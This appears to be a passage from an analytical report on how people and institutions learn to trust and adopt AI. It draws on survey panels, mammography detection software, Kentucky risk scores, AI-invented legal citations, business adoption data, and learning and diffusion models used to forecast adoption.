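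Analysing only the people who answered every survey removes this error, but the people who left may have changed differently. If average willingness fell by 0.2 points among the 434 who stayed, a rise of only 0.15 points among the 573 who left would leave the original group's average unchanged.

Dropout is a less likely explanation for the contrast between personal and professional writing. The same people rated both kinds of task, so a general loss of enthusiasts should have lowered both ratings. Dropout could produce the contrast only if the people who left had been especially willing to delegate personal writing.

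Even so, the contrast doesn't prove that people learned AI was bad at personal writing. They may instead have learned that a birthday message means less when a machine writes it, or that friends disapprove, and a better model would not reverse those lessons. Answering the same questions six times can also make people careless, and Henestrosa's notes list fatigue as a possible problem in the first and last surveys, which were longer.

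### Trust that splits in three

A much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), suggests why a single question about trust can miss what people learn. It surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months.

| | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36) | Third survey (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
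| Reliability, from 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data safety, from 1 to 8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Consider AI use in a thesis cheating | 67% | 39% | 70% |
| Don't consider AI use at work cheating | 57% | 69% | 70% |

Over time, people rated AI as more reliable but less safe with their data. The average of the two ratings was 5.0 in the first survey and 4.9 in the third, so a single trust score combining them would have barely changed while daily use almost doubled. People also grew more accepting of the ethics of using AI at work, but their views on using it for theses showed no lasting change.

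The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. People joined and left between surveys, so this was not a true panel. If the first and third groups were separate samples, the rise in reliability would be about twice its standard error and the fall in data safety about 1.7 times, so both changes could easily be due to chance. A higher reliability rating also doesn't mean that participants were better calibrated. On the hardest of four maths problems, their belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points.

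Larger panels exist, but most have measured other things. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more, a reason for rising use that is unrelated to accuracy. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) measured the same people's trust twice, but only over eight weeks and at one American state transport department. In November, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) still called for long-term studies of whether people keep the same limits on AI after it succeeds or fails. A large panel that tracked trust and use together through 2026 would fill the biggest gap in this evidence.

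### Why use can rise without trust

People who trust AI more tend to use it more, but the link is loose. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a survey of 934 people in which those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust used AI 0.31 standard deviations more often. *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, 2026), on Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis, reports that people often considered AI riskier and less trustworthy than human experts but still preferred it in some situations.

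People can sensibly use AI more without trusting it more. Suppose someone expects AI to answer a question correctly 80% of the time and her own search to succeed 85% of the time. AI takes one minute, searching takes ten, and she values her time at 20 cents a minute. AI then saves her $1.80 of time, while searching adds five percentage points of accuracy, so she should use AI whenever a right answer is worth less than $36 to her. If AI used to take five minutes, the limit was $20. Her use has risen because AI got faster, even though she trusts it no more, and she still searches for the answers that matter most.

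The polls are consistent with this account, but they include no questions about time or money, so the effect of AI becoming quicker or less expensive to use remains a plausible guess. The Leibniz panel began just before Apple built AI into its phones, which made AI easier to reach. Comparing owners of the new phones with everyone else might show how much convenience matters, though people who buy new phones may be keener on AI anyway.

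Gallup's results offer some evidence that better products have contributed to the growth in AI use. They suggest that the public has noticed AI improving, but a shift of six or seven points in three years looks too small to account for most of that growth.

Rutgers reports that 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI, and 44% use it for work. If both figures refer to the same group, about 70% of those who use AI at work have to, so their use is a poor guide to their opinion of it. Yet personal use grew by 23 percentage points and work use by 12, so pressure from employers can't fully explain the growth unless many people first used AI at work and then began using it at home.

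The idea that trust depends on the task has the broadest support. It fits the Rutgers answers about AI assisting with decisions versus making them, the Leibniz contrast between personal and professional writing, and perhaps the split between reliability and data safety. Pollsters can measure trust by task, as *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) did for six kinds of information, with each participant answering for two. If pollsters also asked participants which of these kinds of information they had used AI for, and surveyed the same people a year later, they could show whether people start using AI for a task before or after their trust in it for that task rises.

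## Hospitals, courts and companies

People also meet AI through institutions, where one person may choose a system, another may use it and a third may suffer from its mistakes. A hospital manager who buys software for reading X-rays doesn't read them, and the radiologist who does may not hear about a tumour she missed. Nobody in the hospital learns how good the software is just by using it, as a household does with a detergent. The hospital has to rely on substitutes for experience, such as outcome records, payment rules, fines and targets.

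### Mammography software

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved it for mammography in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*.

Early tests were encouraging. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms. All 120 had originally passed as normal, but 31 came from women who developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the software and 42% with it. With the software, they also recalled 24% of the healthy women for further tests, up from 17%.

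The software marked something on 82% of the cancer-free mammograms. In ordinary screening, about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, so at that rate a radiologist would see more than 160 marked mammograms from healthy women for each woman with cancer. The radiologist would have to get used to dismissing marks, and might then dismiss a mark on a real cancer.

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for the software in 2002. It paid when radiologists used the software, whether or not it helped them find a cancer. By 2008, they were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

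In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 facilities. At the seven that had installed computer-aided detection software, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by almost 20%, with no clear gain in cancers found. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the debate about how well the software worked in practice, but still expected it to become more important.

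In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so the question was whether the software could replace one of them. Fourteen years after the American approval, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. They started with 1,049 abstracts, rejected 996, and found too little evidence in the rest to answer the question.

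The largest study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015), compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
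| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The study wasn't a randomised trial, so hospitals with the software could have differed from those without it in ways that hid a benefit. But 107 of the radiologists had worked both with and without the software, and they caught a smaller share of cancers when they had it. Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers were paying more for something with no established benefit to women, and put the cost at over $400 million a year.

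Radiologists hadn't discovered this themselves partly because each sees too few cancers. One who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year sees about ten women with cancer. Even if the software raised the share she caught from 80% to 90%, she would need about 100 cancers with it and 100 without it, or 20 years of reading, for the difference to be twice its standard error. Detecting the two-point difference in the table would take her more than 400 years. She would also have to find out about the cancers she missed, which usually come to light months later and sometimes at another hospital. Lehman and colleagues could detect the difference because they had a research network that linked mammograms from 66 facilities to later cancer diagnoses.

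Medicare stopped paying separately for the software in 2017 and included it in the price of a mammogram. That removed the financial incentive to add it, but a hospital that already owned it had little to gain by switching it off. Keen and colleagues (2018) found that about 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had the software in 2016, a year after the big study, almost the same share as in 2008. Their figures end just before the payment change, so they can't show its effect.

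Payment rules can speed up learning if the money depends on collecting evidence. Medicare already pays for some treatments only while patients take part in a study. If it had done this for mammography software in 2002, hospitals might have learned a decade earlier whether the software worked. Instead, Medicare paid the same whether or not anyone kept records, so hospitals had a reason to buy the software but no incentive to check it.

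None of this is evidence against newer mammography AI, which works differently. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

### Risk scores in Kentucky

Most American courts use risk assessment tools to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. As *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) explains, state officials hire developers to produce scores that compare each defendant with large numbers of past cases. The scores estimate how likely the defendant is to flee or be arrested again. Judges didn't choose these tools and, unlike radiologists with their software, often disagree openly with the scores.

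In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores was release without bail money, but judges could overrule it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

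Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that even this small effect faded as judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016.

Judges may have learned that the scores were poor, but they were badly placed to find out, because they could see only what released defendants did. Suppose a judge thinks that 25% of defendants with low scores will miss a court date, when the true figure is 10%, and gives her estimate as much weight as 100 observed cases. If she releases the next 100 defendants with low scores, about ten will miss a hearing, and her estimate will fall to about 17.5%. If she releases only ten of them and jails the other 90, about one will miss a hearing, and her estimate will fall only to about 23.6%.

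This belief trap could explain why so many judges never followed the scores, but not why others followed them at first and then stopped. Stevenson found that missed hearings and new crimes rose along with releases, so judges may have reacted to a few bad cases. They may also have worried about blame, since people may hold a judge responsible if a released defendant commits a crime, while hardly anyone will notice a defendant who was jailed unnecessarily. A judge who worries about this could ignore the score even if she believes it is accurate.

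Judges can also have aims that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. The judges considered young defendants less to blame, and more evidence about the score's accuracy wouldn't have changed that.

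A researcher could tell these explanations apart by comparing judges whose first few low-risk releases went badly by chance with judges whose first few went well. If the unlucky judges abandoned the scores sooner, they were reacting to results. If both groups abandoned them at the same rate, habit would be the more likely explanation.

Kentucky did little to help its judges learn. The Intercept reports that nobody oversaw how they used the scores and that they faced no penalty for ignoring them. Penalties could have forced judges to follow the scores, but might have made them follow bad scores as readily as good ones. Regular reports on what happened to released defendants would have been more useful, especially if they compared judges. When judges receive cases more or less at random, a stricter judge can learn from the most lenient judge's results what would probably have happened if she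 had released some of the people she detained.

### Citations that AI invented

Courts also have to deal with other people's use of AI. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and people cite them in court documents without checking that they exist. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about this. With some exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented.

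The list contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 by 8 May 2026 and 2,334 on 23 November, the latter according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The total number of cases can only rise, so the number of new cases is more informative, and it seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

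The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. Bloomberg Government counted 712 at the end of December, so the total for those years has since grown by a third. If the third-quarter figure grew by 23% and the first-quarter figure stayed the same, there would be no fall between them. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so the latest decisions partly reflect how people used AI months ago.

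### Who files them

In most cases, the person who filed the invented material had no lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn counted 160 American cases up to October 2025 involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 law firms and other offices involved in those 114 cases, half were lawyers working alone and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers.

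The figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Small firms make up much of the profession, and Pfefferkorn notes that their lawyers often have little time or support. A big firm may use AI just as much but have someone to check the citations before a judge sees them.

Of the 34 cases that named the lawyer's tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, and others involved products made for legal research. Such products search real legal documents before they answer, but a study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

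Sometimes the invented material comes from the court itself. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case involving two invented precedents, and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### A rising count while everyone learns

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, complained that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. It counted 239 American cases involving lawyers, about twice as many as Pfefferkorn had counted four months earlier.

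The number of people caught with invented citations can rise even as users learn, if new users keep arriving. Suppose 1 in 100 people gets caught in their first three months of using AI for legal work. After that, users are more careful, and the figure falls to 1 in 1,000 every three months.

| Quarter | New users | Cases from new users | Cases from earlier users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
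| 2 | 20,000 | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 70 | 170 |

The total more than quadruples by the third quarter, even though each person reduces their risk by 90%. It then falls by 60% because fewer people are starting, although nobody is learning faster than before.

The legal system has gained many new AI users. The Decoder reports on a study of 4.5 million federal civil lawsuits, in which the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer stayed at about 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. One in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work this year, up from 80% a year earlier.

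Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appear in the records more than once, accounting for at most 12 of the 114 cases, which also fits this explanation. But most of the cases were recent, so a lawyer who hadn't changed her habits would have had little time to get caught again. Some people don't learn from a first warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court it wouldn't happen again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

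A falling count can be misleading too. Charlotin thinks the decline is largely due to better AI models and tools, in which case users may be no more careful than before. The mistakes may also be getting harder to find. Calvert (2026) points out in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that AI also produces false quotations and false claims about the law, which are difficult to discover. Anyone can search for a case to check that it exists, but someone has to read a real case to find a false claim about it. If these errors replace invented cases, courts will notice fewer mistakes and lawyers will get less evidence about when AI fails.

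### Who pays for the mistake

The risk of a fine gives lawyers a reason to check AI's work before they have a bad experience themselves. It also gives the other side a reason to look for mistakes. Scientists have no opponent with the same incentive. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

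Even in court, most lawyers will never see anyone punished for filing AI errors. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented case for every 41,000 American lawsuits since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, admits that the estimate leaves out errors that nobody caught. A lawyer who never checks her citations could easily go years without trouble and conclude that she doesn't need to check them.

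Monetary penalties also fall more often on lawyers than on people who represent themselves. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database on 8 May, 28 involved people without a lawyer and 18 involved lawyers. The database lists a monetary penalty for nine of the lawyers and for none of the people who represented themselves, most of whom received a warning. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* does count at least 24 fines against people representing themselves in the United States since mid-2023, more than half of them since December. But someone who goes to court only once can't apply what she learns to a later case, and the next person in her position probably won't hear about it.

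It makes more sense to reach these people before they file. UNC Law Library mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A court could also check citations automatically when a document arrives, which would give every filer the immediate feedback that helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

General warnings are less promising. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warned students checked its summaries more often but not its maths. Some already trusted it with maths, and some said they were short of time. Lawyers might similarly learn to check that a case exists without learning to check what the AI says about it.

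Liability can also give an institution the wrong incentive. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI committee. When he learned that quotations in his filing were false, he removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate description of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. If a policy protects a firm whether or not it works, the firm has much more reason to write one than to check whether anyone follows it.

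### What businesses expected and what they did

Businesses have no equivalent of Charlotin's database, but the US Census Bureau asks them whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in six months. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 5.4% did in February 2024. About 6.6% expected to be using it by early autumn. The actual figure that autumn was about 6%, so use grew from February by roughly half as much as businesses had expected.

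That is only one comparison, and the gap of about half a percentage point is small. Use kept growing and was close to 10% by August 2025, so businesses were right to expect growth but expected it a few months too soon. A forecaster could use their plans as a guide and allow extra time.

The totals don't show whose plans went wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 businesses, 54 use AI now and 66 expect to in six months (50 of the current users and 16 others), but only 60 end up using it. Perhaps all 50 kept it and only 10 of the 16 started, which would suggest that businesses underestimated how hard it is to start. Or perhaps all 16 started but only 44 of the current users kept it, which would suggest that some tried AI and were unexpectedly disappointed. That would be evidence of learning. The Census Bureau surveys the same businesses several times over a year, so its researchers could check which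 is closer to the truth.

Changes in survey questions make comparisons over longer periods less reliable. In late 2025, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI use in any function, instead of only in producing goods or services, and the share reporting use jumped from about 10% to about 17%. Anyone who compared the new figure with plans from six months earlier would wrongly conclude that businesses had been far too cautious in predicting their use of AI.

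Most businesses in the 2024 study neither used AI nor planned to, and the most common reason they gave was that AI didn't apply to their work. Many were probably right. But a business that is wrong about this is in a belief trap, and may change its mind only when a competitor succeeds with AI.

### Abandoned projects

Companies that do try AI often give up on particular projects. *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in North America and Europe. The share of respondents whose companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into use rose from 17% to 42% in a year. On average, companies dropped 46% of their trial projects.

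These figures are less bad than they sound, because a company can abandon most of its trials and still profit. Suppose a trial costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of leading to a system worth $1 million. A company that runs ten trials will, on average, abandon eight and end up with systems worth $2 million after spending $1 million. A company that never abandons a trial may be too timid, or unwilling to admit failure. The rise from 17% to 42% might also mean that companies were trying more ambitious projects, since the survey counts projects but doesn't measure their difficulty.

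What a company learns from an AI project depends partly on why the project ended. The most common obstacles in the survey were cost, data privacy and security. A company that stopped for one of these reasons may have learned nothing about whether the AI was accurate. If managers remember only that "we tried AI and it didn't work", they may turn down a later system that is cheaper and keeps data on the company's own computers. A short record of what the trial measured and why it stopped would help whoever decides next time.

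Companies can also keep projects they should abandon. The manager who proposed a system usually has a say in judging it, and may not want to report that it failed. Employees' impressions are of limited help, as METR's first trial showed, so someone with no stake in the result should compare work done with and without the system.

### Buying and setting targets

An institution can learn a lot about AI software before buying it by testing it on past cases. Suppose a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year is considering new mammography software, and has kept 400 old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. Running the software on those mammograms would show what share of the cancers it flags, to within about 3.5 percentage points. The hospital would need eight years to find 400 new cancers.

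The test would show what the software marks but not how radiologists respond to the marks. The 2003 test did include radiologists but still made the software look better than everyday use did, perhaps because people read more carefully when they know it's a test. A hospital could also switch the software on for a random half of its patients in the first year. It would soon see a rise in recalls, but one hospital would have too few cancers to measure accuracy, so many hospitals could pool their results.

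The vendor is often in the best position to pool results. If 100 companies each see three serious failures, each may think it was unlucky, while the vendor knows about all 300. The vendor has little reason to tell them unless the contract requires it. Buyers could ask for reports of failures at other customers and for the right to leave early if there are too many. Without such terms, a company with a three-year contract gains little from learning about failures, because it has to keep paying until the contract ends.

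Once a system is in place, managers often want to see people using it. Requiring people to use it can get them out of a belief trap, but the requirement does harm if it continues after they have learned where the system fails.

Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases a month and has learned that AI does better than its staff on 600 of them and worse on the other 400. Its manager sets a target of using AI for 80% of cases. To meet the target, the team has to use AI for 200 cases that it would rather do by hand. If AI is right five percentage points less often than staff on those cases, the target causes ten extra errors a month, while the manager's chart shows AI use rising from 60% to 80%.

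The target also makes it harder for the manager to learn where the AI is weak, because she can infer much less from which cases the team keeps back. She could learn more by requiring everyone to try the AI on each kind of case for a month, then letting them choose when to use it and recording what they stop using it for.

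## Forecasting adoption with a learning model

Hospitals, courts and companies have to plan for how much people will use AI in a year or two. Forecasting this with a learning model requires four inputs: what people initially expect of the AI, how fast they learn, how accurate the AI is and will become, and how people's beliefs affect their use. The forecaster then calculates each group's use month by month and adds up the totals.

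### A forecast for 100 people

Suppose 100 people do the same kind of work and get 75% of it right without AI. They differ in what they expect of AI and in how fast they learn.

| Group | People | Accuracy they expect from AI | Share of their error they correct in a month of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 40 | 90% | 30% |
| Cautious | 30 | 70% | 20% |
| Doubtful | 30 | 55% | 20% |

Someone who gives AI only half her tasks sees half as much evidence, so she corrects half as much of her error. The share of tasks she gives to AI follows a rule like the one in Ma and colleagues' ChatGPT model:

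1 / (1 + e^((75 − belief)/5))

A user in the model gives AI half her tasks if she thinks it is as accurate as she is, 73% if she thinks it is five points better and 27% if five points worse. Each month's use gives her evidence that changes her belief, and with it how much she uses AI the next month. At the start, the hopeful group gives AI 95% of its tasks, the cautious group 27% and the doubtful group 2%, which makes 47% overall.

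The table shows what happens next if the AI is mediocre, good or improving.

| Share of all tasks given to AI | AI stays at 70% | AI stays at 85% | AI starts at 70% and gains a point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| After 3 months | 35% | 49% | 37% |
| After 6 months | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| After 12 months | 23% | 59% | 43% |
| After 24 months | 21% | 62% | 68% |
| After 24 months, if everyone knew the AI's accuracy | 27% | 88% | 98% |

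With the mediocre AI, use falls by more than half as the hopeful group learns that it is mediocre. With the good AI, use climbs while the cautious group learns, then levels off far below the best level. The doubtful group is close to a belief trap. After two years, its members give AI only 3% of their tasks, and they would need about four years to reach one task in eight. Someone who saw only total use might wrongly conclude that everyone who could benefit from AI was already using it.

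Use falls for six months even though the AI improves every month, because the hopeful group's expectations are still falling toward the AI's actual performance. A forecaster could easily mistake this dip for a sign that the product is failing. Without the hopeful group, use would climb steadily from 14% to 48%.

These figures describe the average member of each group and leave out luck, which would make some people give up on a good AI after a few bad answers. A serious forecast would simulate thousands of individuals with different expectations and add new users over time, who would start with lower expectations than the early enthusiasts.

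### Curves that spread by imitation

Forecasters of new products often use the Bass model instead, in which people adopt a product after hearing about it from other users or from outside sources such as advertising. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, writes the rate of new adoption as

(λ × p + γ) × (1 − p)

where p is the share of people who have adopted, λ is how fast news spreads from users and γ is how fast it arrives from outside. When news spreads mainly between users, the curve is S-shaped: slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end.

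The Bass model's formula has no term for the product's quality or for adopters who quit. The model can therefore describe how many people have ever tried AI, but it can't produce the dip in the table.

Young shows that the shape of an adoption curve can sometimes rule out contagion, in which people adopt just because they come into contact with the product or its users. The test divides each month's new adoption by p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who have already adopted. Under contagion, this ratio must keep falling, however much people differ in how readily they adopt, and adoption can't speed up once half of people have adopted. If people instead wait for evidence that the product has worked for others, the ratio can rise, and adoption can keep speeding up well past that point.

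Suppose adoption grows by 4 percentage points a month when it stands at 20%, and by 7 points a month when it reaches 50%. The ratio of monthly growth to the product of the adopting and non-adopting shares then rises from 0.25 to 0.28, so contagion alone can't explain the curve. If growth at 50% were 6 points instead, the ratio would fall to 0.24, which fits contagion but doesn't rule out learning.

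Even a rising ratio doesn't prove that people are learning, because the ratio can also rise when people adopt only after enough others have. The test also assumes that each person's λ and γ stay the same. A much better AI model could get people talking about AI more, and adoption might then speed up late even under pure contagion. Finally, the test needs frequent data, because two surveys, like the Rutgers ones, can't show whether growth is speeding up.

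Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, are more doubtful about inferring causes from adoption curves. They find that a typical curve may be consistent with either social learning or differences in people's thresholds for adopting, and that researchers need other information to tell how much each matters.

Adoption is harder to forecast when users can quit. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who use an old product, a new one or both. People using one product add the other after encountering it often enough within a limited time, and people using both drop one if they don't use it enough. When the two products share the market for a long time, most people may be using both, each product may have its own loyal users, or people may keep trying the new one and giving it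 up. A forecaster could tell these cases apart by also counting first trials, returns and departures.

The 100 people in the example learn only from their own use, but in practice the doubtful group would also hear from the others. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (Bu, Melatos and Evans, 2025) simulates students who judge an AI tool by both their own results and their classmates' opinions. If all the students trust one another, even those who never use the tool learn how good it is. But a single student who stubbornly holds a wrong opinion can keep the others wavering indefinitely between that opinion and the truth. Word of mouth could therefore shorten the plateau in the table, or prolong it if a respected colleague has dismissed AI.

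### When the AI keeps improving

Even people who use AI constantly can fall behind if it keeps getting better. Suppose its quality rises by d points each period and a user gives new evidence a constant weight K. Each period the improvement adds d to the gap between the true quality and her belief, and the new evidence then removes a share K of the total. The gap settles where these two effects cancel out, at

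(1 − K) × d / K

If the AI improves by one point a month and K is 0.1, her belief settles 9 points behind the AI's actual level, so it matches the AI's level nine months earlier. If she started with an accurate belief, she would be 6.5 points behind after a year. With a K of 0.3, she would settle only 2.3 points behind.

Someone who has stopped using AI gives no weight to new evidence, so if her estimate of its accuracy was 9 points too low when she stopped, it will be 33 points too low two years later. In the table's last column, the doubtful group still expects an accuracy of about 58% after two years, when the AI has reached 94%.

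A user who treats quality as fixed, as in the standard learning model, also falls further behind the AI's actual quality, however much she uses it. She gives each month's experience equal weight, so her belief is roughly an average of everything she has seen. That average is 11.5 points behind after two years and 23.5 after four.

Lovett (2008), in *Unstable Consumer Learning Models*, works out how much weight people should give new evidence when quality changes. It depends on two variances: D, for how much quality itself changes between experiences, and S, for how much experiences vary around the current quality. When quality is fixed, the best weight shrinks towards zero. When it changes, the weight settles at the value of K for which

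D / S = K² / (1 − K)

A K of 0.1 is therefore best when D/S is about 0.011. At that ratio, if a month's experience typically differs from the true quality by 20 points, the true quality typically changes by about 2 points a month.

Lovett tested how people learn by having 151 students wait through ten simulated oil changes and predict the next waiting time after each one. The average waiting time stayed the same over the first four visits, but only about 23% of the students learned as if it were fixed. Over the last six visits, the average changed for some students, and 12% of them learned as if it were fixed, compared with 37% to 38% of those whose average stayed the same. So most people expect quality to change, and they notice to some extent whether it does.

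Lovett's median estimates of D/S imply that students eventually gave each new experience a weight of about 0.34 to 0.44. With weights that high, AI users would be only a point or two behind if they learned as much from a month with an assistant as students did from one wait. But AI users may learn more slowly, because errors in an AI's answers are often harder to see than the length of a wait. The three-task experiment, in which people revised their ratings too little, also suggests slower learning.

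In Lovett's model, quality is as likely to fall as to rise, so a sensible user doesn't expect improvement. A user who does expect improvement could avoid the lag by raising her estimate by a point every month. If progress then stopped without her noticing, her estimate would eventually be 9 points too high with a K of 0.1.

The choice of model also affects what researchers conclude from past behaviour. Lovett simulated people who wrongly believed that quality was changing and fitted two models to their choices. The standard model gave badly biased estimates, but the one that allowed for change worked well whichever way people learned. Ma and colleagues treat ChatGPT's value to each user as fixed, so their estimates could have a similar bias.

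### When people lose the skill to go back

So far, we have assumed that people's accuracy without AI stays constant, but it may fall if they stop practising. Suppose someone correctly believes that an AI is right 70% of the time. If she is right 75% of the time without it, then under the rule, she uses AI for 27% of her tasks. If long reliance has reduced her own accuracy to 65%, she uses it for 73%. Her estimate of the AI's accuracy is still correct, and using the AI is now the better choice, but her work is worse than it was before she started using it.

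Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how skill erosion could affect a whole group. In the model, people work either alone or with AI, and tend to copy colleagues who do better. Work done alone is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the person's skill, which grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI.

A group of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the group returns to working alone only if that value falls below 0.32, in the model's standard settings. Between the two thresholds the group stays as it is, whether everyone uses AI or nobody does. An expert who goes back to working alone starts with almost no skill, and others follow only if she recovers enough of it before giving up.

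If people relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI doesn't have to become as bad before people stop relying on it. How fast skills fade doesn't change either threshold, but it does affect how easily a group becomes dependent on AI.

A temporary advantage can also have lasting effects. Lambiotte temporarily raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, in a version of the model where people occasionally try either option at random. Assuming people reconsider their choice about once a week, a 15-week boost never had a lasting effect, but every group that had a boost of 17 weeks or more was still relying on AI long afterwards.

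The number of AI users and the average skill in a group aren't enough to predict whether the group will keep using AI. Lambiotte started several groups in the model with 70% of people using AI and the same average skill. Some ended up with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. Skill among people who still worked without AI did about three times as much to move a group away from AI as the same amount of skill among AI users.

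Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the thresholds and the 17 weeks are only illustrative. The main version assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it, but Anthropic's coding data suggest that people who know the task get more out of an agent. If so, losing skill would make AI less useful too, which could weaken the effect. If AI-assisted work loses value as more people do it, because it starts to look alike, the model can settle into a stable mix of users and non-users instead of locking in.

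An organisation could check whether any of this applies to it by having its staff do a few tasks without AI every few months. Forecasters could also use the results to judge whether people could go back to working without AI if they wanted to.

### What experts expect

Expert panels forecast the total directly, without modelling. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 8% of work hours, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market question based on the same panel.

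The same share of AI-assisted work hours can describe very different workplaces. The share would be 18% if 45% of workers used AI for 40% of their time, or if 90% used it for 20%. More than half of workers would have no experience of their own to learn from in the first case, while almost everyone would keep getting evidence in the second, so use could grow quickly if AI improved. A panel could distinguish the two cases by also forecasting the share of workers who use AI.

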